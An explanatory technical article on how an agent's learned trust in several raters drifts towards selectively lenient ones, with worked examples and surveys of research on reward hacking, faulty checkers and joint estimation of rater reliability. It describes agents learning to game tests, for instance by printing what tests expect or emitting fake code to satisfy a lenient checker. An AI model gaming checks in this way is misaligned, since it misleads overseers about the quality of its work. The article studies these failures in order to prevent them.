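# How an AI agent's learned trust in its raters can drift towards lenient ones, and what prevents it

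## Raters, leniency and why an agent would learn whom to trust

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. For many AI systems, the reward comes from paid annotators, users who press a thumbs-up button, a model built to imitate them, or another AI that evaluates the output. A rater is any such source of feedback on the agent's output. An agent with several raters has to combine their scores, and it can learn from experience how much weight to give each one. If it bases those weights on how well it scores with each rater, the weight can shift towards the most lenient raters.

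Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and it gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing on or off based on the current temperature. At first the policy switches the heater on or off at random, but after many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

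With a language model, the prompt replaces the temperature and the whole written answer replaces the switch, but no instrument measures how good an answer is. Developers therefore build a reward model as a substitute. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

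The learned reward is an imperfect substitute for the true reward, meaning how good an output is by the designers' intent. The true reward never enters the computation directly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, define reward hacking as the case where optimisation drives the policy to outputs that score well under the learned reward without being correspondingly good. The survey's examples are repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers. A reward model can predict people's choices accurately on the data it has seen and still fail as a training target, because the policy moves on to outputs that were rare in those data and concentrates on the ones the model overrates.

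### A model of the rater

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that rater *m* gives at time *t* as a sum of three terms:

$$r_t^{(m)} = R^*(s_t,a_t) + b_m(s_t,a_t) + \epsilon_t^{(m)}$$

Here *R\** is the true reward of action *a* in situation *s*, *b* is that rater's bias, and *ε* is noise that averages to zero. The kinds of leniency differ in the form *b* takes.

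- **Uniform leniency** is a positive bias of about the same size for every output: a teacher adds two marks to every essay.
- **Selective leniency** is a bias that is larger for some outputs than for others: a code reviewer approves anything that passes the visible tests.
- **Flattery** is an output that agrees with or praises the rater, and it earns extra marks from a rater who is selectively lenient towards it: a user rates an answer highly because it confirms their own theory.
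- **Discrimination** is how far a rater's scores separate good outputs from bad ones, whatever their average level: one wine judge's marks run from 4 to 19, while another gives nearly everything 14.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists selective leniency among the common errors in preference data. Longer answers look more helpful, for example, and people prefer a fluent answer even when it is wrong.

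Some invented numbers show why the shape of the bias matters more than its size. Suppose a coding agent can write a working program, with a true reward of 8, or a shortcut that merely prints what the tests look for, with a true reward of 3. Leaving noise aside, four raters might score the two like this:

| Rater | Working program | Shortcut | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
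| Uniformly lenient (+2 on everything) | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Selectively lenient (+6 on the shortcut) | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Weakly discriminating | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |

The uniformly lenient rater does no harm to the agent's training, because the better program still scores five points higher, but the selectively lenient rater teaches the agent to cheat. Uniform leniency has no effect at all in pairwise comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that such data show only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

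Ghasemi and Crowley sort raters somewhat differently. Their truthful raters have a bias near zero, and their sycophantic raters reward whatever the agent already tends to do. Their adversarial raters have a bias that runs against the true reward, *b* ≈ −*C·R\**. They also put lazy annotators who reward shortcuts in this class, though lazy annotators need not be hostile. When *C* is between 0 and 1, the bias only narrows the gap between good and bad outputs, as with the weak discriminator in the table. When *C* is above 1, it reverses the ranking.

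The equation assumes that there is one true reward against which to measure each rater's bias. Often there isn't, because one user wants the detailed answer that another finds tiresome. When a rater departs from the average because their preferences differ, it would be a mistake to call that bias.

### What equal averaging loses

The simplest way to combine raters is to average their scores. This would work well if their errors were all noise, because independent errors cancel out and the variance of the average shrinks as more raters are added. But the average score also contains the raters' average bias, so averaging a thousand raters who all like long answers removes most of the noise and keeps the preference for long answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier work on annotators, where variation between labels often follows a pattern.

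Even when raters are unbiased, weighting them equally makes poor use of the more accurate ones. Suppose two unbiased raters have noise variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has variance 2.5, so the agent would do better to use only the first rater. It would do better still with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which bring the variance down to 0.9, but to choose those weights it has to know which rater is less noisy.

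Real annotators vary in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn that a method that ignores this variation can learn a biased reward. Annotators also differ in how they use the scale. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for each rater's use of a 0–100 scale, notes that naive pooling fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. In the four-rater table, equal averaging gives the working program 8 and the shortcut 5.5, which preserves their order but halves the true gap.

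The alternative is to give each rater a trust weight *w* and let the policy train on the weighted sum:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_m w_m\, r_t^{(m)}$$

The agent has to estimate these weights itself. For pairwise choices, a common method, described by Liu and colleagues, is to give each annotator a reliability parameter *β*. The chance that the annotator picks the better of two answers is σ(*β* × the difference in true reward), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. With a difference of 1, an annotator with *β* = 2 chooses correctly about 88% of the time, and one with *β* = 0.2 about 55%, which is close to chance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the hidden true preference together, alternating between the two. This method needs no answer key, but it can treat an error that most raters share as the truth. A single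 number per rater is also crude, because the same person may judge code very well but medical advice poorly.

### Trust learned from verified facts

Learned trust works when something outside the raters settles who was right. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated a community whose members learn whom to consult without reasoning about anyone's record. They used probability judgements from 376 people on 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and gave each simulated agent one person's answers, which stayed fixed. Each agent has an urn that starts with one ball for every member of the community, including the agent itself.

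In each of up to 1,000 rounds, an agent picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to ask. The simulation then reveals whether the claim is true and compares the agent's answer with the informant's by Brier score. This is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. If the claim is true, an agent that said 0.6 scores 0.16 and an informant who said 0.9 scores 0.01. The agent adds a ball with the informant's name if the informant did better, and a ball with its own name otherwise.

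This is enough to find the experts. In a typical run, the correlation between how often the others consulted an agent and the share of claims it classified correctly rose to about .81. The correlation with the average Brier score reached about −.53, which is weaker but in the expected direction. The update rule may explain some of the difference, because a win earns one ball whatever its margin, so a bold forecaster faces no extra penalty for being badly wrong. A lenient agent that answered "probably true" to everything would still gain little, because it would tend to win on the true half of the claims and lose on the false half.

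A second version pools all the urns, so reputation spreads. Over 1,000 simulations of each version, the pooled one found the best forecasters faster. The standardised effects were mostly very large, but the absolute differences in correlation were more modest.

The simulation also shows that learned trust can reward luck. An informant who happens to be right on one claim gets a ball, which makes the agent more likely to consult that informant again. Douven and Kriegeskorte call the result "dead wood" and say it is why consulting others helped most early on, though the benefit was still substantial at the end. They suggest adding a second urn for failures, so that an agent could learn to remove an informant.

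*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in language models. A model receives a question, its peers' answers, and a history of each peer's answers to earlier questions, which doesn't show which answers were correct. In a first experiment, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong, and the researchers trained small models on whether their final answers were correct. They then swapped the peers' roles at test time. A model that had learned to trust the reliable peer should now have adopted its wrong answers, but most scores barely changed. Qwen 2.5-3B's score on mathematics problems, with the peers' reasoning visible, fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. The model had mostly been judging the answers themselves and had learned little about the peers who gave them.

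Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. One version also rewards the model during training for correctly naming the reliable peer. In the two-peer experiment, this version raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the same mathematics problems from 86.5% to 100%. Without the split, adding the naming reward lowered accuracy on those problems from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave bare answers, because the one-stage model used cues in the current round to earn the reward without studying the history.

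A harder test used four peers: one was given the right answer and three were instructed to slip in errors. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, with the peers' reasoning hidden, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% alone, 84.4% when it saw the peers' answers without their history, and 97.8% with peer profiles. The much smaller Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2% with profiles, higher than Qwen 3-30B's 75.6% without them. When the reliable peer became unreliable at test time, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, which shows that it was relying on the peers' reputations.

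These tests were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The gains were less consistent when the peers were simply models of different strength. The models could also recognise a good record only where they could tell which past answers were right. On GPQA, the larger models the researchers checked identified the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. The two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

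### When the raters award the outcome

In both experiments a good record means being right, because a known answer decides who wins the ball or earns the training reward. If there is no known answer and the agent judges its raters by its own results under them, those results are the rewards that the raters themselves give. A rater's good record may then mean only that it scores generously. An agent that wrote the working program and the shortcut equally often would average 5.5 under the accurate rater and 8.5 under the selectively lenient one, so the rater who rewards cheating would look like the best guide of the four. The agent cannot tell from these averages whether a rater's guidance made it better or the rater is merely generous. To restore an outside standard, Ghasemi and Crowley propose Epistemic Source Alignment, which checks raters against occasional independently verified facts.

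This failure is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a model's tendency to side with a user's beliefs even when those are incorrect. In ordinary sycophancy, the agent's policy changes as it learns to say what its raters like to hear, but its trust weights stay the same. When trust drifts, the weights change, and they can do so even if the policy doesn't. With equal weights on the four raters in the table, the working program scores 8 and the shortcut 5.5, so a policy trained on that sum learns to write working programs. Suppose the selectively lenient rater gains weight and the other three share the remainder equally. Once that rater holds more than about 0.79 of the total, the shortcut scores higher and ordinary training teaches the agent to cheat, even though no rater has changed a single mark.

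## How trust learned from reward moves to the lenient rater

A rater can gain that much weight through an ordinary updating rule from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and gets feedback after each one. The program receives advice from several experts, without being told which is best, and gives each expert a weight. After every round it multiplies each weight by exp(−rate × loss), where the loss measures how badly that expert did, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this rule Hedge and traces it to Freund and Schapire in 1997. Other authors call it exponential or multiplicative weights. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) describes the rule as concentrating probability on the predictors that perform better.

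An agent with several raters can run the same rule on the rewards they give. High rewards are good and high losses are bad, so the minus sign goes:

$$w_m(t+1)=\frac{w_m(t)\,e^{\eta r_t^{(m)}}}{\sum_k w_k(t)\,e^{\eta r_t^{(k)}}}$$

Here *η* is the rate, which sets how strongly a single round counts. The denominator is the same for every rater, so it cancels in the ratio of any two weights. After *T* rounds, the ratio for raters C and A is

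$$\frac{w_C(T)}{w_A(T)}=\frac{w_C(0)}{w_A(0)}\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t^{(C)}-r_t^{(A)}\big)\Big)$$

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the equivalent formula for losses, in which each weight is its starting value times an exponential of the running total.

Ghasemi and Crowley's model of a rater (true reward plus bias plus noise) shows what goes into that total. If both raters score the same output, the true reward appears in both scores and subtracts out:

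$$r_t^{(C)}-r_t^{(A)}=b_C-b_A+\epsilon_t^{(C)}-\epsilon_t^{(A)}$$

Over many rounds, the noise averages to zero, and only differences in the raters' bias still change the weights. A rater who overrates everything by 0.3 gains weight relative to one who overrates everything by 0.1, at the same speed whether the agent's work is excellent or worthless. The quality of the work cancels out only if every rater scores the same outputs. If each rater sees a different sample, one may also gain weight by happening to see better work, regardless of how accurate that rater is.

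*Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation, shows that the average loss of a learner using Hedge approaches that of the best expert in hindsight, meaning the one with the smallest total loss. This guarantee still holds when the loss is 1 minus the reward, but the best expert is then the rater who gave the highest marks overall. The agent is therefore guaranteed to earn almost as much reward as if it had trusted the most generous rater from the start. The problem is the choice of loss, since Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the same update favours truthful raters when the loss is based on errors against verified facts.

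### Three raters over a hundred rounds

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Like the coding agent earlier, this agent can do honest work or take a shortcut. Three raters score both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rater | Honest work | Shortcut | Average if the agent does half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C (lenient) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

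With equal weights, honest work earns 0.733 and the shortcut 0.483, so a policy trained on the combined reward learns to do honest work. Suppose the agent now updates its trust weights at a rate of 0.1, while the policy, for now, still does honest work half the time and takes the shortcut the other half. C's average score is 0.475 higher than the other raters', so C's weight grows by about 4.9% per round relative to each of theirs.

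| Rounds | C's weight | Reward for honest work | Reward for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.733 | 0.483 |
| 25 | 62% | 0.805 | 0.685 |
| 50 | 84% | 0.861 | 0.840 |
| 75 | 95% | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.896 | 0.938 |

The shortcut scores 0.5 lower than honest work with A, 0.3 lower with B, and 0.05 higher with C. If C has a share *w* of the total weight and A and B split the rest equally, the shortcut earns more reward overall when 0.05*w* is greater than 0.4(1 − *w*), which means when *w* is above 8/9. C's share passes 8/9 after about 58 rounds.

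The reversal happens even if the agent has only ever done honest work. C still scores that work higher than A and B do, and the reversal comes after about 123 rounds. C then holds 90% of the weight, slightly more than 8/9, because A has gained on B and penalises the shortcut more heavily. If the agent then happens to try the shortcut, it will earn more reward than it does for its usual work, and training will reinforce the shortcut.

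Once the policy turns to shortcuts, the weights move faster because C's lead per round grows from 0.475 to 0.75 over A and 0.65 over B. A return to honest work wouldn't undo the shift, since C also gives the highest score for honest work. A lower rate only delays the reversal. At a rate of 0.01, the half-and-half policy reaches it after about 584 rounds. A low starting weight for C, which *Online Learning* interprets as a prior over the experts, also delays it. If C starts with 1% of the weight instead of a third, the reversal takes about 140 rounds.

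If the lenient rater marks honest work down, the outcome depends on how often the agent already cheats. Suppose C gives honest work only 0.4 and still gives the shortcut 0.95. The agent would then learn to trust C more, relative to both other raters, if shortcuts make up more than about 29% of its work, and less if they make up under about 24%.

### What each kind of leniency does to learning

C attracts weight because it gives high scores, and it does damage because it prefers the shortcut. A rater can give high scores without preferring the shortcut. The next table varies only the third rater, keeping A and B, the rate of 0.1 and the half-and-half policy the same. The lead is the combined reward for honest work minus the combined reward for the shortcut.

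| Third rater | Honest work | Shortcut | Its weight after 100 rounds | Lead at equal weights | Lead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly lenient (A's scores plus 0.25) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 86% | 0.433 | 0.486 |
| Same score for everything | 0.925 | 0.925 | 98% | 0.267 | 0.007 |
| Selectively lenient (C) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 98% | 0.250 | −0.042 |

The uniformly lenient rater gets most of the weight, and the training signal improves slightly because this rater separates good work from bad as sharply as A does. The rater who gives everything the same score gets as much weight as C but doesn't distinguish good work from bad, so it mainly dilutes what A and B contribute. Honest work still earns more, but only slightly.

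Normalising the rewards removes this rater's offset. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The method takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction takes out anything a rater adds to every answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, set out the arithmetic for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability *ρ⁺* and rejects a right one with probability *ρ⁻*, regardless of anything else about the answer, the expected reward is

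$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where *r\** is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group average removes the constant *ρ⁺* and leaves the true signal, shrunk by the factor 1 − *ρ⁺* − *ρ⁻*. A checker that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones therefore delivers 60% of the signal. The rater with a single score for everything has the same effect on a weighted sum: if it holds weight *w*, it shrinks the other raters' signal by the factor 1 − *w*.

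Dividing by the standard deviation scales a small lead back up, but it also scales up the noise. If that rater has 98% of the weight and its scores vary at random by about 0.05 from one answer to the next, this variation is about seven times the remaining lead of 0.007. A rater that scores answers too close together can hurt training even if it always ranks them correctly. In an experiment with a small language model, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance in its rewards trained the policy worse than less accurate reward models did.

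The harm from dilution also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study they review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It reached 75.85% without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30%.

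GRPO normalises the combined reward, which protects the policy from an offset, but the trust update still uses the raw scores, so the weights keep moving. Standardising each rater's scores before combining them makes C's preference of only 0.05 for the shortcut count as much as A's preference of 0.5 for honest work. C then needs only half of the weight to reverse the ranking, and if the trust update still uses raw scores, it reaches that weight after about 15 rounds.

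Selective leniency favours some answers over others, so subtracting an average doesn't remove it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built it into a checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers, and in some runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to the figures Gupta and Joshi give, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like Python code and then gave an arbitrary number as its answer.

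Another version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Because nearly every answer earned the full reward, the model had little to learn from and its progress stalled. A rater that is lenient only towards certain wrong answers can therefore end up giving everything the same score, because the model has learned to produce only what that rater accepts.

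The overall error rate at the start predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even where the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. Their experiments used a single checker and no trust weights, so they are relevant to the last stage of the drift, when one lenient rater supplies nearly all the reward.

Leniency that nobody planted can do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the unit tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and found that close to half of the reward they leak goes to code that is actually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. The harm depends largely on whether the policy can find a reliable way to trigger the leniency. In the experiments with planted words, the model didn't learn to exploit a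 word that worked only half the time.

### Trust based on training loss, progress or stability

An agent could also judge its raters by other signals from its own training, as some published methods do. A lenient rater would score well on some of these signals and badly on others.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses the training loss to choose among reward models. It does this with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs, while still sometimes trying the less familiar ones. In the main experiments, the bandit picks one of four reward models for each batch of 16 prompts. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable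 relative to the rejected one.

The bandit's payoff is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The DPO part of the loss is low when the model favours the preferred answers by a wide margin, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the reward model's rankings are informative and consistent. LASeR uses the scores only to rank answers, so a rater gains nothing by being uniformly lenient. A rater that scores everything alike should do badly, since its rankings would be arbitrary and the model couldn't learn to predict them.

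A selectively lenient rater might do well. The loss reflects how easily the model learns a ranking, whatever the ranking rests on, and a preference for longer answers may be easier to learn than a preference for sound reasoning. This is an inference from the formula. Nguyen and colleagues report no such drift, and most of their results count against it:

- **Accuracy:** LASeR averaged 76.3% on three reasoning benchmarks, against 75.1% with the best single reward model and 73.7% with the average of all four. Another of their baselines gave each reward model a weight and adjusted the weights by the multiplicative rule after every batch. It reached 74.1%.
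- **Agreement with people:** On a set of labelled preferences, the reward models that the bandit selected agreed with the labels more often than any one reward model did throughout.
- **A different payoff:** Nguyen and colleagues also tried paying the bandit by how much more accurate the preferred answers were than the rejected ones. The average fell to 73.9%. One possible reason is that this payoff is zero whenever both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong.

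The robustness tests leave the question open. Moderate random noise in the scores lowered LASeR's accuracy by 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 points for a baseline that used the reward models in a fixed order. But selective leniency, unlike random noise, shifts scores in one direction. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a related bias, in which the bandit could end up "spuriously favoring certain RMs" (reward models) if a reward model is built on the same model that writes the answers.

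Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, also based the payoff of their successor method, BayesianRouter, on the DPO loss. They checked its choices more directly, by replaying 2,939 human-labelled pairs of answers and counting how often the selected reward model agreed with the label. The version that learned only from the training loss was right on 85.68% of pairs, compared with 84.48% for choosing a reward model at random and 87.65% for always using the best one. The training loss therefore helped only a little in picking the right reward model. The full method reached 88.23%, and most of the improvement came from a component that had already learned from human-labelled preferences and scored 87.92% by itself. Wu and Lu also found that LASeR's selection algorithm often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They think this probably happened because it had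 few observations of each reward model and the prompts were similar, and they don't mention leniency.

Learning progress is another possible signal. *DynamixSFT* (2025) uses it to choose among training datasets. The method takes one trial step on a small batch from each dataset, measures how far the loss falls, and samples more from the datasets where it falls furthest. It doesn't involve raters, but an agent could similarly judge each rater by how much its reward from that rater improves. Any constant offset in a rater's scores would cancel, because it would be present both before and after the improvement. In the three-rater example, switching from the half-and-half policy to honest work alone raises A's average by 0.25 and B's by 0.15, and lowers C's by 0.025, so A would gain the most trust.

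However, this signal favours any rater who scores honest work and shortcuts very differently, whichever they prefer. If a rater scored honest work 0.2 and the shortcut 0.95, an agent that was turning to shortcuts would see its score from that rater improve by 0.375. That rater's advantage would at least be temporary, because the improvement stops once the agent has learned what the rater likes, whereas a rater favoured for a high average score keeps gaining weight indefinitely.

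*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases trust on the stability of learning. Its Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework gives a trust value to each experience instead of each rater. The monitor records how far the policy shifts between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. In the experiments, a clustering algorithm sorts the experiences into a stable and an unstable group every 1,000 steps. The trust value is the probability that an experience belongs to the stable group, and the regulator multiplies the experience's contribution to training by this value.

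The main test was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When random values replaced 30% of the rewards, the framework raised the average return from 804.6 to 854.4, a small gain compared with the spread between runs. It raised the worst return from 383.1 to 633.5. When the random values appeared only in certain states, it raised the average return from 1,054 to 1,914.

Random rewards can make a policy unstable, which the monitor can detect. A rater who always rewards the same shortcut gives the policy a consistent target, so learning from that rater might look stable. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case, and their closest results are mixed. In one experiment, they reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust fell, then recovered once the rewards were correct, so the method can react to a consistent error. However, policies also change most at the start of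 training, which may explain part of the fall.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with ten classes and gave two of the classes consistently wrong labels for the first 30% of training. Despite these errors, the classifier's uncertainty dropped quickly during that phase and stayed low afterwards. They don't claim that such signals are enough against an adversary who adapts to the learner. They argue that an algorithm relying only on momentary signals such as reward or loss can sometimes perform well and still settle on biased beliefs that it cannot correct without outside information about reliability.

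### Why the drift looks like good judgement

In the three-rater example, a log of the trust weights would not look suspicious. It would show an average reward of 0.925 under C and 0.45 under each of A and B, with C's weight rising smoothly from 33% to 98%. The agent's average combined reward would also rise, from 0.608 to 0.917, even though its work had not changed. To an engineer reading the log, C would look like a source with a good record gaining influence, and the agent's results would seem to improve as it relied more on C.

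Learning whom to trust from experience can also work less well than keeping trust fixed, even when reward plays no part. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) discusses simulated agents that revise their trust in a source based on their own beliefs, so their trust and their beliefs affect each other. In one comparison, the agents began with a trust of 0.66. When the source was right more often than not, the agents that revised their trust ended up slightly less accurate than those that left it alone.

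The log would look much the same if C were a real expert and the agent had checked every rater against known answers, as Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulated agents did. In both cases, the weight of the source with the better record grows exponentially relative to the others. The engineer can't tell the two cases apart from a log of weights and average rewards. That would require each rater's separate scores for honest work and for shortcuts, and an independent way to know which outputs were which.

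## Estimating trust and reward together

Statisticians have long had methods for estimating raters' reliability without an answer key. Accurate raters tend to agree with one another, while careless ones make mistakes on different items, so the same labels can be used to estimate both the right answers and each rater's reliability. Generous marks don't raise a rater's estimated reliability, as they would if an agent judged raters by its rewards. But these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, and raters can also agree because they share a bias.

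Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's "true" response. The method alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

1. **Estimate the answers.** For each item, work out how probable each answer is from the raters' labels, giving more influence to raters with low estimated error rates.
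2. **Estimate the raters.** Treat those probabilities as a provisional answer key, and count how often each rater gives each label for each answer.

A majority vote can supply the first provisional key. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of such methods, write the first step as

$$P(y=k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; d(k)\prod_m A_m(\ell_m,k)$$

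Here *d*(*k*) is how common answer *k* is, and *A*ₘ(ℓₘ, *k*) is the chance that rater *m* gives the label ℓₘ when the true answer is *k*. Suppose there are two equally common answers, and a rater is right with probability *p* whichever is true. That rater's vote then adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports. This is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 0 for one who flips a coin. If a rater is right only 10% of the time, the vote adds −2.2, so it is evidence for the opposite answer.

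The method often works well. Ibrahim and colleagues compare it with majority voting on three datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on one, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on the third. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which majority voting fails because most raters answer at random, but the Dawid-Skene estimate still converges quickly on the right answers.

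Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, one rater's label doesn't help predict another's. This may not hold for raters with similar training. The alternation can also settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the first guess.

### Trusting, ignoring or flipping a rater

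Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip*, apply joint estimation to reinforcement learning. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from raters who watch two trajectories, which are recorded stretches of an agent's behaviour, and choose the better one. It fits a single reward function *R* for everyone and a trust value *α* for each rater. The probability that rater *k* prefers trajectory *i* to trajectory *j* is

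$$P_k(i \succ j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j))\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This resembles the reliability parameter *β* described earlier, except that *α* can be negative. Training adjusts *R* and the trust values together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The gradient of the loss with respect to a rater's trust is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}=\sum\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)-y\big]\,\Delta R$$

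where Δ*R* is the difference in reward and *y* is 1 if the rater chose the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Training moves *α* against this gradient. For example, suppose the first trajectory's reward is higher by 2 and a rater's trust is 0.5, so the predicted chance of choosing it is 73%.

- **A reliable rater** chooses it. The gradient is −0.54, so trust rises.
- **An inverted rater**, who always prefers the worse trajectory, chooses the other. The gradient is +1.46, so trust falls, eventually below zero. The model then reads this rater's choices backwards and learns from them.
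- **A random rater** does each half of the time. The average gradient is +0.46, which pulls trust back towards zero. Near zero the two effects cancel.

Hosseini and colleagues had to make some changes before this trained well. Trust values could grow without limit, so they pass each one through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Early in training, all the values stayed near zero and little learning took place, so they also divide by the largest magnitude:

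$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac{\tanh(\alpha_k)}{\max_j|\tanh(\alpha_j)|}$$

At least one rater therefore always has a trust of 1 or −1. They also give raters with larger trust magnitudes more weight in the loss.

Every rater starts with a trust of 0.01, which normalisation turns into 1. The first updates to the reward therefore weight all raters equally, and the trust values then measure each rater against the resulting reward.

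The main experiments used four simulated raters. Three were reliable, and the fourth gave either inverted or random labels. Each rater labelled different pairs, so the method couldn't compare two raters' labels for the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues tested two robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld (sweeping an object into a target area and opening a door) and a running task from DM Control, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

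On the sweeping task with an inverted rater, TriTrust-PBRL came close to matching an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, a standard method that trusts all raters equally, failed to learn the task. The learned trust in the inverted rater turned negative early and stayed negative. TriTrust-PBRL had a smaller advantage with a random rater, where RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, did about as well for much of the sweeping task. On the running robot, TriTrust-PBRL beat the other methods with an inverted rater but didn't match training on the true reward. With a random rater, it did no better than the other methods.

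Another experiment varied the mixture of five raters and the number of labels for a walking robot. These are some of the final rewards:

| Raters | 500 labels | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reliable | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 3 reliable, 2 inverted | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 reliable, 3 random | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 reliable, 3 inverted | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

Random raters mostly delayed learning, and two reliable raters eventually prevailed over three random ones. But two reliable raters never prevailed over three inverted ones, and the result got worse as more labels came in.

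### Why the labels cannot settle who is right

Hosseini and colleagues prove a theorem about what the choices can reveal. It requires that the comparisons link all the trajectories together, and that the raters are linked by comparisons they have in common. Any two solutions that fit the choices equally well are then related by

$$R'=aR+b,\qquad \alpha'_k=\alpha_k/a$$

for some constants *a* ≠ 0 and *b*. The normalisation fixes the size of *a* at 1 but leaves its sign open. If *a* = −1, every reward difference and every trust value changes sign, and their products stay the same.

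Suppose the fitted reward puts honest work 2 points above the shortcut, with a trust of 1 for Ann and −1 for Bob. The model predicts that Ann will choose honest work 88% of the time and Bob 12%. The predictions stay the same if the shortcut is instead 2 points above honest work and the two trust values are swapped, so no number of further choices could show whether Ann or Bob is right.

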